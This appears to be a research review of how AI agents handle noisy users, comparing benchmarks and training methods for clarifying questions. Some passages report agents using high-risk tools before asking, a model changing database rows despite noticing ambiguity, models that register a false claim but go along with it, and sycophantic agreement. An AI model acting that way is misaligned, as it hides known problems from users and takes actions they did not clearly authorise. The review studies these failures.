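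This is evidence that one rule can adapt to different stakes. However, all four tasks involve information the agent lacks, so they do not test transfer to contradictions or false premises. The method also might not handle false premises unaided, because it can value a question only by comparing the possibilities on its list. If every possibility assumes that the customer has a travel credit, the method will assign no value to asking whether the credit exists.

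### Missing details benefit most

In DRIFT-BENCH, released in February 2026, Bao and colleagues compared how much clarifying questions help with different kinds of noise. They used 200 tasks in databases and operating systems, where an agent can inspect the current state, and 150 that use online services through an API, a fixed format for sending requests to another program. At least two of three reference models had solved each task in its original form. The team then introduced the four flaws described earlier: intention (such as irrelevant remarks), parameter (missing details), premise (false assumptions) and expression (unclear wording).

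Seven models attempted the tasks three times, with and without permission to ask the user. When allowed to ask, they could request a missing value, offer a choice of interpretations, report an obstacle, propose an alternative, or ask for confirmation before a risky operation. The table shows their average success rates in per cent. "Fall" is the share of the original success rate that the flaw removed when the agents could not ask.

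| Flaw | Database and system tasks: fall | No questions | Questions allowed | API tasks: fall | No questions | Questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | 50 | 41 | 60 | 20 | 55 | 33 |
| Expression | 46 | 46 | 61 | 13 | 64 | 39 |
| Premise | 41 | 50 | 59 | 34 | 45 | 29 |
| Intention | 44 | 48 | 56 | 18 | 56 | 38 |

In the database and system tasks, clarifying questions raised success by about 19 points when a detail was missing, and by 18 to 23 points for every model except Llama 4. When the request contained a false premise, questions raised success by only 9 points, and all seven models gained less than they did when a detail was missing. One likely reason is that an agent can see from a tool's requirements that a date is missing, but it has to suspect a false premise, such as a film festival that never happened, before it can ask about it.

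Questions also helped less with flaws of intention, which is expected if the message already contains everything the agent needs. The average gain was 9 points, but Llama 4 gained 27 and the other six models averaged about 6. Llama 4 succeeded on 59% of these flawed requests when it could ask questions, slightly above its 58% on the original requests, so its gain may reflect something other than recovery from the flaw.

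The paper gives two different sets of scores for GPT-5.2. Without clarifying questions, its success on requests with missing details is 46% in one table and 22% in another. Each score in the lower set matches a whole number of successes out of 123 attempts, the total from running the 41 operating-system tasks three times, so that set probably omits the 159 database tasks. The difference matters most for false premises, where the gain is 0.8 points in the lower set and 8.2 in the full set. The table above uses the full set.

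All these gains may overstate how much questions help with real users. Because the simulator steers the agent back to the original request, even a poorly aimed question can get the missing information, whether or not the agent has identified the flaw in the request. Agents can also fail after asking good questions. In one published case, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked three relevant questions about an unclear request, received the details, and then repeatedly wrote a faulty script.

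### Why did questions hurt in API tasks?

In the API tasks, allowing questions lowered average success for all four flaws, by 25.12 points for expression flaws. Bao and colleagues call this a "clarification paradox" and describe the drops as universal, but their results for individual models don't fit that description. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, when the agents could ask questions.

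| Model | Parameter | Expression | Premise | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −3 | +2 | +4 | +1 |
| GLM-4.7 | +6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −1 | +2 | −5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6 | −11 | 0 | −4 |
| Qwen3 | −49 | −44 | −28 | −21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −47 | −59 | −38 | −49 |
| Llama 4 | −55 | −62 | −50 | −48 |

Three models account for most of the fall. Once they could ask clarifying questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in at most about 5% of tasks and Llama 4 in at most about 7%, whatever the flaw. The other four models show little consistent change. It is unclear why asking questions helped these four so little here, when it helped them in the database and system tasks.

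Bao and colleagues propose two causes for the losses, each illustrated by a pair of runs of the same task:

- **Broken formatting.** In one task, the agent correctly formatted its first request to the API when it could not ask questions, although it failed later. With the option to ask, it repeatedly left out quotation marks and mismatched brackets, so the API could not read its requests.
- **Giving up early.** In another task, the first API call returned no results. Without the option to ask, the agent moved on to the second part and succeeded. With the option, it abandoned the attempt after the same setback, without asking anything.

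The team also suggests that the longer conversation distracts agents from the details of the API. Two pairs of runs are enough to show that these failures happen, but too few to show how common they are. Even so, the near-total failure of Gemini and Llama 4 looks more like a formatting problem than the result of badly chosen questions.

In the second case, the agent did not ask a question, so the harm came from the extra option in its instructions. Bao and colleagues did not test the original, clear requests with that option switched on, so we cannot tell how much of the loss is related to user noise. A developer whose agent fails this way should probably check the prompt and the output format before concluding that clarification is unsuitable for API tasks.

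These figures come from the February preprint, which Bao and colleagues later revised for the ICML 2026 conference.

### Agents often act before they ask

A clarifying question is most useful before an action that is hard to reverse. Bao and colleagues therefore measured a "safe action rate", the share of tasks involving high-risk tools in which the agent did not use such a tool before asking for clarification or refusing. In the database and system tasks, the rate was nearly 60% for flaws of intention but only about 29% for missing details and false premises. Missing details had the largest gain from clarification but one of the lowest safe action rates, which suggests that agents often use a risky tool first and ask later.

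This measure also counts an agent as safe if it never uses a high-risk tool, so an agent that does nothing scores perfectly. The measure is best read alongside task success.

Agents also sometimes notice a problem and act anyway. In one run where DeepSeek V3 could not ask questions, a user told it to update a column with a "sensible" value wherever two rows were "adequately related". The model noted the ambiguity, decided that rows with the same number of games played were related, and changed the data, though it could have stopped instead.

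The user's manner matters too, because it affects how informative the answers are. Bao and colleagues gave their simulator five personas from research on decision-making styles:

| Persona | How the simulated user responds | Average success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Quickly and impulsively | 70 |
| Intuitive | From instinct, with little patience for detail | 70 |
| Rational | Precisely, and asks for complete information | 67 |
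| Dependent | Defers to the agent and seeks reassurance | 65 |
| Avoidant | Vaguely, without committing to an answer | 57 |

In the earlier formula, the avoidant user has a low r. Bao and colleagues describe this persona as the hardest for every model, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B both did worse with dependent users. Those two models seem to have more trouble with a user who hands the question back to the agent than with one who evades it.

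Questions did not make conversations much longer. In the database and system tasks, successful attempts averaged 4.8 rounds when requests were clear, and between 5.4 and 5.9 when requests were flawed and the agent could ask questions.

### Prompting an agent to look for faults

DRIFT-BENCH lets agents ask questions at any point, whereas *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) prompted its agents to check every request before using a tool. To find out which faults to cover, the researchers asked ten volunteers to write an instruction for each of 100 APIs, then sorted the problematic instructions.

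| Fault | Share of problematic instructions, % | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | 56.0 | Setting an alarm without giving a time |
| Incorrect information | 17.3 | Logging in with the wrong account details |
| Beyond the tools' abilities | 15.3 | A request that none of the available APIs can fulfil |
| Several possible references | 11.3 | Asking who directed a film that has several versions |

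The smallest total that fits these percentages is 150 of the 1,000 instructions. The volunteers had seen the APIs and were writing for a study, so the shares may differ among ordinary customers. Still, the result agrees with Yang, Xu and colleagues' finding that underspecification was the most common difficulty in real chatbot conversations.

The benchmark built from this survey, NoisyToolBench, contains 200 requests that the team altered by hand to introduce one of the four faults. Its automatic user is less helpful than the one in DRIFT-BENCH. The NoisyToolBench user compares the agent's question with the expected one and gives a prepared answer only if the two are similar. Otherwise, it replies that it has no more information.

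The team's "ask-when-needed" prompting gives the model the request and the API's documentation, with instructions not to use the API until it has everything required. The instructions cover missing details, errors and impossible requests, and include worked examples for different faults. The table compares average results for this prompt and ordinary step-by-step prompting across eight models, from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

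| Fault | Asks the right question: ordinary prompt, % | Ask-when-needed, % | Correct final answer: ordinary prompt, % | Ask-when-needed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 38 | 78 | 21 | 38 |
| Several references | 21 | 69 | 18 | 30 |
| Incorrect information | 18 | 53 | 13 | 28 |
| Beyond the tools' abilities | 24 | 77 | – | – |

(For impossible requests, the right response is to say so, and the benchmark does not score a final answer.)

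The prompt helped with every fault, but incorrect information remained the hardest to question. A message doesn't show that the password in it is wrong, or that a customer who typed 21 June meant 12 June. An agent could reasonably try the password and ask only if the login fails.

Strong reasoning did not lead models to ask clarifying questions on their own. With the ordinary prompt, o3-mini never asked the expected question for any of the four faults. With the new prompt, it did so for 78% of the requests with missing information. This suggests that models fail to ask at least partly because of their default behaviour, which a short instruction can change.

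The extra checking did little harm on clear requests. Across the four models tested, success on 200 such requests changed by −3 to +4 points. Most agents asked no more than about one unnecessary question per request, but Gemini 1.5 asked 5 to 9 for some faults when the team combined the prompt with a search through many possible actions.

The prompt describes the same kinds of faults that appear in the test, so these gains are on noise the prompt was built for. A simple test of transfer would be to describe only missing information in the prompt and see whether the agent also questions incorrect information, but Wang, Shi and colleagues did not try this.

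### Asking more is not the same as recognising noise

A prompt that only makes an agent ask more often will appear to help with many kinds of noise, so test sets need cases where the agent should stop asking. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes such cases. It has 6,120 short conversations, made by continuing each of 1,020 ambiguous questions with six simulated users. At each turn, the model must either ask a clarifying question or answer. The main test scores that choice. In a separate test, a language model and human raters grade the quality of the model's questions from 0 to 5.

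After a first clarifying question, the model should answer if the user replies precisely or refuses to say more. It should ask again if the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. The table shows the percentage of times models made the right choice.

| User's reply | Right choice | Average of ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 66 | 37 | 69 | 97 |
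| Refuses | Answer | 44 | 36 | 41 | 73 |
| Vague | Ask | 77 | 95 | 82 | 37 |
| Off the subject | Ask | 84 | 96 | 89 | 60 |
| Contradictory | Ask | 79 | 92 | 82 | 42 |
| Factually wrong | Ask | 73 | 94 | 70 | 39 |

Much of the difference between models is in how inclined they are to ask at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores very well on all four kinds of bad reply, but it also asks again in most cases where the user has just given a precise answer. Qwen2.5-7B tends not to ask. A model that always asked would be right with four of the six users, for an average of 67%, and the ten tested models averaged only 71%. A high score on contradictory replies is therefore weak evidence that a model recognised the contradiction.

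Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little, particularly as conversations grow longer. The scores above don't support a general bias toward asking too little, since most models did worse when they should have answered than when they should have asked. The reported average also drops from 77% at the first turn to 54% at the second, but the scoring may explain part of this. For each model, the second-turn figure is within about a point of its first-turn accuracy multiplied by its average with the six users. That would happen if the benchmark counted a conversation as correct only when both choices were right. In that case, accuracy at the second turn alone would be 71%, a much smaller fall.

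The rule for refusals also suits a chatbot better than a booking agent. If someone asks for a good film but declines to name a genre, the chatbot can suggest something popular. A booking agent cannot safely book anything if the customer will not give a travel date.

Luo and colleagues then built ClarifyAgent, which splits the decision into steps. It extracts the details given, predicts which of the six kinds of user is replying, records whether each detail is present, missing or in conflict, and then decides whether to ask. This raised average accuracy from 71% to 88% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 58% to 88% with Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike a blanket instruction to ask, it improved the Qwen model's handling of refusals and all four kinds of bad reply, though accuracy with precise users fell from 97% to 85%.

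The step that identifies the type of user seems important, because without it the Qwen version's average fell to 82%, with the largest losses on vague and contradictory replies. But the agent picks from the same six types that appear in the test, and the type largely determines the right choice. The result therefore shows the value of recognising known types of user, but not how the agent would treat a type outside those six.

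### Training agents to ask

Developers can also train a model to decide when to ask. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, start with conversations in which the right move at each point is known. For each one, a larger model writes a response that makes the wrong move, such as answering when it should ask. The method, ACT (action-based contrastive self-training), then improves on these pairs during training:

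1. The model being trained writes its own response.
2. If it makes the wrong move, the response becomes the new bad example.
3. If it makes the right move, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer.
4. The whole exchange becomes a good example if the answer is acceptable and a bad one if not.
5. Direct preference optimization makes the good example more likely and the bad one less likely.

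The third and fourth steps reward a question based on what the model does with the reply. These steps improved accuracy in an experiment with 50 training conversations about financial tables. When the model had asked a question, its eventual answers scored 57 for accuracy with the full method, 50 without the simulated continuation, and 44 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations.

ACT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank as the training set grew. On a set of database requests, half of them ambiguous, ACT produced the right query 44% of the time when trained on 50 conversations, compared with 22% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 250 conversations, the figures were 52% and 51%. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 14,000 conversations reached 63%, so ACT is mainly useful when data is scarce.

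After training on 250 conversations with either method, the 7-billion-parameter model chose correctly between asking and answering more than 99% of the time on the database requests. The ambiguous requests were systematically altered versions of clear ones, so the model may simply have learned to spot the alterations. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it would notice ambiguity that arose in some other way.

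Chen, Sun and colleagues trained and tested models on ambiguous or underspecified questions about financial tables, reading passages and databases, using a separate model for each task. They did not test whether an agent trained this way also notices contradictions.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and learns from the attempts that score best. This works poorly when every attempt gets the same score, which happened in 76% to 81% of groups of attempts at the start of training on τ²-Bench. An agent that asked for the right date but failed to complete the booking received no more credit than one that never asked.

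InfoPO gives a separate reward for each reply that affects what the agent does next. After the user answers, the method takes the agent's next action and calculates how likely the agent was to choose it with the answer and with "No information found" in its place. The reward is

r = average over the words of the action of [log P(word | conversation with the answer) − log P(word | conversation with the answer hidden)].

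If the customer answers "12 June" and the agent then books that date, the question earns a high reward because the booking would have been much less likely without the answer. A polite question whose answer changes nothing earns almost no reward. The extra reward has more weight when all the attempts at a task have similar outcomes.

This reward is close to the value of information, but it measures whether an answer changed the agent's action, not whether the change was an improvement. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.31 across the three benchmarks when trained on this reward alone, compared with 0.46 with the full method and 0.27 before training. The distinction could matter particularly for false premises. If a customer claims a travel credit that does not exist and the agent tries to use it, the customer's answer has changed the agent's action without improving it.

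Kong and colleagues checked whether the agent was simply learning to ask broad questions. Of the turns with the highest information rewards, 59% asked about specific task details and 12% were open-ended questions. On two of the three benchmarks, the agent first learned to have longer conversations with shorter messages, and on one of these it also came to ask its most informative questions in the opening turns. On τ²-Bench, where conversations were already long, it learned to take fewer turns.

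The users in InfoPO's training mainly withhold information and reveal it when asked. InfoPO's theoretical result covers the same situation, showing that an agent must gain roughly log M units of information to reliably identify which of M equally likely wishes a user has. The result assumes that the user has one definite wish. A customer who wants both 8 a.m. and after noon does not have one yet.

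The method did transfer in other ways. It outperformed earlier training methods on three kinds of task left out of its training, and also in a puzzle game and an online shop, neither of which involves conversation. Its scores also held up when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, and on τ²-Bench they rose from 17% to 22%. These tests change the task or the simulator, but the main difficulty in the conversations is still missing information.

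## Can agents handle users who contradict themselves or are mistaken?

Customers who leave out a date can usually supply it when asked, but those who make incompatible requests or wrongly believe they have a travel credit often haven't realised that anything is wrong. The agent has to find the problem before it can ask a useful question, and the right response depends on what the problem is.

### Four cases that look alike

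Suppose a customer writes, "Book me on the 8 a.m. flight to Denver on Friday 12 June." The table lists four messages the customer might send next.

| Case | Next message | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Change of mind | Saturday would suit me better. | Book Saturday's flight. |
| Conflict | I have a meeting in Boston until noon that day. | Point out the clash and ask whether to look for a later flight. |
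| False premise | Add both my suitcases, since economy includes two. | Explain that economy includes one, give the price of a second, and ask whether to add it. |
| Slip | Use the voucher from booking 4718. | Check the account, find a voucher from booking 4781 instead, and confirm that one. |

Each message doesn't match either the customer's earlier request or the airline's records, and the wording alone doesn't show which case it is. Here, "Saturday would suit me better" is a change of mind. If the customer had also mentioned a wedding in Denver on Friday evening, the same sentence would conflict with that plan.

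It helps to separate wishes from facts. Customers decide what they want, so a new wish can replace an old one, but the baggage rules and a booking number stay the same even if a customer gets them wrong.

A fixed rule such as "follow the latest message" therefore works only when the user has changed their mind. In the meeting example, it would book the customer on an afternoon flight, although they might have preferred to skip the meeting. It would also promise a free suitcase that the fare doesn't include and look for a voucher that doesn't exist. Asking about every mismatch is safer but tiresome, because the agent would question a customer who had plainly chosen Saturday and ask about a booking number it could look up itself.

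Agents sometimes accept a user's mistake or ask an unnecessary question when they could check the facts themselves. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* reports agents that accept a user's inaccurate description of a device instead of running an available diagnostic, and agents that question the user because they wrongly assume they lack a tool.

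### Noticing, telling and resolving

To handle a conflict, an agent has to notice it, tell the user, and resolve it by acting on the user's choice or the correct fact. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured these steps separately. They wrote 100 instructions for tasks such as drafting an email, then added requirements that conflicted with existing ones, such as "at least 10 sentences" after "exactly five sentences".

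The best models did well when asked whether an instruction contained a conflict. Average F1 scores were 92% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85% for GPT-4o. F1 penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. About half of the test instructions contained a conflict, so a model that always answered yes would score about 67%. Claude's scores are consistent with finding nearly every conflict but also wrongly reporting conflicts in 26 of the 100 instructions that had none.

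The models told users about conflicts much less often. When the same kind of instruction was presented as an ordinary request, with one or two conflicts in it, GPT-4o carried on without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned them in 45% of cases, asking the user what to do in 36% and choosing a solution itself in 9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts in 32% of cases with one or two and 64% of cases with five or six.

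Models also tended to satisfy whichever requirement came later. He and colleagues confirmed this by placing the added requirement before the original one in some instructions and after it in others. The models behaved roughly as if the later requirement were a newer message, although order within a single message is a poor sign that the user has changed their mind.

Conflicts are harder to spot when they have to be inferred. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 300 conversations in which the last message continues the request, openly revises it, or implicitly conflicts with it. In one implicit conflict, a user planning a trip for "my wife and kids" later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show.

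The team tested 16 models on 60 silent conflicts. On average, the models pointed out the conflict in 20% of their ordinary replies and identified it 25% of the time when asked to classify the message. Claude Opus 4.8 did better when asked (40%, against 28% in ordinary replies), but GPT-5.5 did worse (12% against 30%). GPT-5.5 must have detected some conflicts that it failed to label, so asking directly doesn't reveal every conflict a model detects. Some of the conflicts are also debatable. For example, the parents might have a babysitter.

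The two benchmarks distinguish a conflict from a change of mind differently. In the training data accompanying their benchmark, Wang, Zhu and Ning count a clash between two explicitly stated requirements as a revision. By that definition, a customer who asks for the 8 a.m. flight and later writes "I can't leave before noon" has changed their mind, and the agent should find a later flight without asking. A model trained on those labels might learn not to ask for clarification in such cases, even though a booking agent should.

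Tests of the last step often don't require the user to make a real choice. For example, *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) adds conflicting product requirements to an online shopping task, but gives the full original task to an agent that asks a suitable question.

### Adding a separate check

One remedy is to tell the model to look for conflicts and ask about them. He et al. tried this on instructions with one conflict and instructions with none. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification, in per cent.

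| Model | One conflict: ordinary prompt | One conflict: told to check | No conflict: told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 96 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 96 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 82 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 84 | 22 |

The prompt almost eliminated silence but produced many needless questions. If one request in twenty contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask about 5 useful questions and 38 needless ones in every 100 requests.

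Another remedy is to have a separate model check the user's answers. *Investigating Answer Validation Using Noise Identification and Classification in Goal-Oriented Dialogues* (Mirabi, Ofoghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this. One copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash interviewed a simulated business owner to set up an optimisation problem, such as how many acres of each nut to plant. A second copy gave correct answers, and a third occasionally replaced them with noisy ones. After human annotators corrected the labels, the dataset contained 1,014 noisy answers.

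The interviewer asked for clarification or confirmation in 414 of the 1,014 cases. In the other 600, about 59%, it carried on without addressing the problem.

| Noisy answer | Number | Addressed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks off in mid-sentence | 156 | 64 |
| Has nothing to do with the question | 222 | 61 |
| Contradicts itself or an earlier answer | 143 | 34 |
| Adds too much information | 186 | 34 |
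| Gives an implausible number | 176 | 31 |
| Contains a mathematical error | 131 | 9 |

The interviewer mostly caught responses that clearly didn't answer the question. It missed those that looked complete, such as a farmer's claim to grow "40 percent almonds and 76 percent pecans". It may be right to carry on after an answer with too much information, since the answer still contains what the interviewer needs. Excluding such answers barely changes the overall failure rate, which becomes 58%.

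Mirabi and colleagues' validation method has two steps. A checker uses the question and the conversation so far to judge whether the answer is acceptable. If it isn't, a classifier assigns it to one of the six types. On 266 noisy answers reserved for testing, Gemini found 64% when used only for the first step. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the team had trained on similar dialogues, found 85%, and about 94% of the answers it flagged were noisy.

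The second step was weaker. RoBERTa correctly classified fewer than half of the 34 contradictions, mainly because the first step had already passed 17 of them as acceptable. These errors matter because the type determines what the agent should do next. The training and test dialogues contained the same six types, so the result doesn't show how the validator would treat an unfamiliar type. The validator also worked on finished conversations, so Mirabi and colleagues could not measure whether it would have improved them.

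Wang, Zhu and Ning also trained a separate checker on 2,487 synthetic examples of continuations, revisions and silent conflicts. Training raised the share of silent conflicts that Qwen3.5-4B identified from 13% to 84%. Claude Opus 4.8, without this training, identified 43%. Qwen3.5-4B's average F1 over the three labels also rose, from 46% to 81%, so the gain did not come from labelling everything a conflict. When the team labelled the training examples less carefully, checking each finished conversation once instead of verifying it step by step, the trained model identified only 24% of silent conflicts.

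### False claims inside ordinary tasks

Chang, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey of LLM Alignment* that false information misleads models more than inconsistent instructions do, because it contains no obvious contradiction. To detect it, the model has to compare the claim with what it already knows. This fits the DRIFT-BENCH finding that clarifying questions help less with false premises.

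*MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models easily handle obvious false premises, and tests them on falsehoods that take several steps of reasoning to detect. Some small models still fail on simpler questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's device. The model invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. Gemma, another small model, did so about 43 percentage points less often.

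Larger models may fail to correct a false claim even when they can recognize that it is false. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine work request. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they were alone and 10% when they were inside a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correction rate fell from 99% to 68%, and Qwen3.5-Plus's fell from 99% to 80%.

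These drops probably overstate the problem for an ordinary customer. The work requests discouraged unsolicited comments, so a model that left a false claim uncorrected was partly following instructions. The team also wrote up to ten versions of the request for each claim and reports how many attempts it took to suppress a correction, so the rates may reflect the worst of several attempts.

To check whether the models had overlooked the errors, the team examined Qwen3.5-9B's internal processing. The false words were about equally surprising to the model in both settings, but attention to the claim in its early layers was about 40% lower when the model went along with it. Chen, Lin and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error but selects a compliant reply. Surprise is indirect evidence of this, since a model can rate a phrase as unlikely without recognising it as false.

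They then tried to restore the corrections without retraining the model:

1. Record the model's internal state when it corrects a claim alone and when it complies with the same claim inside a task.
2. Average the differences over many such pairs, which gives a direction d.
3. While the model writes a reply, replace its state h at one middle layer with h + αd, where α sets the strength of the push.

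On Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the correction rate from 0% to 58%. A second method, which amplifies the words of the suspected claim, was the only one compared that preserved or improved reasoning on both models tested.

Pushing a model to correct users more often helps only if the model can tell which claims are false. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on real Reddit questions, half of which rested on a false premise. Prompting a model to check premises led it to dispute 57% of the questions without a false premise. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) also warns that weak premise checks make models worse at ordinary questions. Tests of false premises therefore need questions without them too. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, includes such questions and counts needless corrections.

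### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

An agent can point out a customer's mistake and then back down when the customer insists. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a test in which the user asks a question that contains a false assumption. After the model corrects the assumption, the user expresses confusion, repeats the claim more confidently, offers an anecdote, and finally questions the model's credibility. The airline customer's anecdote might be that they took two suitcases for free last year.

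Chen, Lin and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from the silence they observed. In their work requests, nobody argues for the false claim, and the pressure comes from the task itself. An agent that has learned to withstand an insistent customer could therefore still let a false claim pass in a routine request. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) separates agreement with users from deference to sources. This distinction also matters for a booking agent, which should trust the airline's current rules over the customer's memory of them.

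Training against sycophancy could make an agent worse at accepting legitimate changes of mind. In the test with four rounds of pushback, the user is always wrong, so a model can get a perfect score by never changing its position. An agent should change its position when a customer writes, "No, I said Saturday would suit me better," but the test can't measure whether training makes it less likely to do so. A better test would include both customers who insist on a false fact and customers who change a preference, and would score the agent's responses to each.

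The results for Wang, Zhu and Ning's checker are somewhat reassuring, though indirect. It was trained on 676 open revisions as well as the silent conflicts, and it got better at telling the two apart. But it only labels messages, and its training did not include users who argue.

### Does learning to clarify carry over?

No one seems to have published a test of whether agents trained or prompted to clarify ambiguous requests also notice contradictions. The closest direct test covers missing details and false premises.

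In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) took questions from four existing collections in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. They made one version of each question with important details removed and another with confident false claims added. In one question with a false claim, a user states that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion, and asks why it rarely causes low blood sugar.

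They then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, one on missing details and one on false claims. A larger model acted as both user and judge, penalising answers given too early and rewarding questions or corrections that addressed the fault. The table shows the results in per cent. "Faults resolved" is the share of answered questions for which the model had obtained every missing detail, or corrected every false claim, before answering.

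| Training | Ordinary questions: correct | Missing details: correct | Faults resolved | False claims: correct | Faults resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 33 | 21 | 44 | 19 |
| Missing details | 74 | 62 | 68 | 63 | 64 |
| False claims | 81 | 62 | 81 | 55 | 89 |

Training on questions with missing details raised accuracy on questions containing false claims by about 18 points, more than training on false claims did. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence of transfer. But the same training raised accuracy on ordinary, complete questions by about 19 points, so general improvement could explain the whole gain. The baseline was the untrained model, and the study did not include a copy trained on an equal amount of clean data.

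Some of the improvement may also come from using the same judge model for the training rewards and the test scores, since the trained models may partly have learned to give answers that it scores highly. After training on false claims, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 99% on the medical questions, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94%. Other judges agreed with the judge model on almost all of 50 conversations about missing details, but that check did not cover the medical scores.

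The share of faults resolved is better evidence of transfer. Training on missing details raised this share from 19% to 64% for false claims, so the model's behaviour changed as well as its accuracy. It's unclear how much of this gain comes from recognising false claims, because both training sets also taught the model not to answer immediately. In conversations with false claims, training on missing details raised the rate of needless questions from 1% to 21%, and training on false claims raised it to 46%.

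A stricter version of the test allowed one clarifying message before the answer. When users made false claims, the untrained model succeeded in 0.5% of cases, the model trained on missing details in 20%, and the model trained on false claims in 26%. This test mainly measures whether a model follows the format. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 1% because it answered immediately in 387 of 400 cases.

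*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often fail to mention ambiguity they can recognise, as they do with contradictions. Most of the ten models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognised 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. In ordinary use, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5%. If models stay silent about ambiguity and contradiction for the same reason, training them to mention ambiguity could also help them mention contradictions, but only those they already notice.

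The evidence that the ability to notice conflicts carries over is weaker. Wang, Zhu and Ning trained Qwen3.5-4B on examples made with a method adapted from *ConInstruct*, which was designed for explicit conflicts within one message. The share of silent conflicts the model identified across several messages rose from 13% to 54%. However, training on data made with a method for generating ordinary conversations raised it to 68%. The team had adapted both methods to the three labels in the test, so learning the labels may explain much of the gain. On one of the three sources of test conversations, the model trained on the *ConInstruct* data identified many more conflicts, but its F1 score did not improve because it made more mistakes elsewhere.

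To look for a shared signal inside the models, Wagner trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. He then applied it to the Reddit questions without further training. Given a random pair of one false-premise question and one sound question, the probe ranks them correctly 65% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on the Reddit questions themselves ranks them correctly 69% to 73% of the time, so most of this modest ability carried over.

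Wagner also used a probe to decide when to apply the premise-checking prompt. Doing so tripled the share of challenges that were justified. His questions were all single messages, and he did not test whether the same signal appears when two statements contradict each other.

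## Does training with noisy users make agents more robust?

Two studies trained agents with noisy users and reached opposite conclusions. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) reported that noisy training made agents more successful with noisy users and slightly more successful with clean ones. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2026) reported that agents trained with users who send incomplete messages served such users no better than agents trained with clear users.

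Both teams used reinforcement learning. (Supervised training also produced a gain with difficult users, from 21% to 25%, in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026).) Both also compared noisy training with a similar amount of clean training, which few earlier studies did. Neither trained an agent on one kind of user noise and tested it separately on another. They disagree on the more basic question of whether noisy training helps even with the noise it was built for.

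### Learning from a group of attempts

The usual method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO then converts each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better the attempt was than the others:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

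Suppose an agent tries to book the Denver flight eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes everything the agent wrote in the successful attempts more likely and everything it wrote in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A limit on the size of each update keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much.

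If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero. InfoPO's extra reward for useful answers was meant to ease this problem. GRPO also gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so an agent that sensibly asks for the missing date but later charges the wrong card becomes less likely to ask for the date. Noisy users make both problems worse because more attempts fail, and more of the failures have little to do with what the agent did at any particular turn.

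### NoisyAgent: mixing clean and noisy attempts

Chen and colleagues' method, NoisyAgent, adds noise to this procedure in four steps:

1. Before a conversation starts, a language model rewrites the simulated user's behaviour to make it ambiguous, inconsistent or full of irrelevant information. The user's goal stays the same. (The appendix adds a fourth kind of noise, out-of-scope requests.)
2. During the conversation, the method corrupts some of the tools' results, with errors, missing data, misleading information or clutter.
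3. The agent attempts each task several times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. The method calculates advantages separately for the clean and the noisy attempts.
4. Training starts without noise. Whenever the gap between clean and noisy success falls below 0.05, or 5 percentage points, the method makes the noise more severe and applies it to more attempts.

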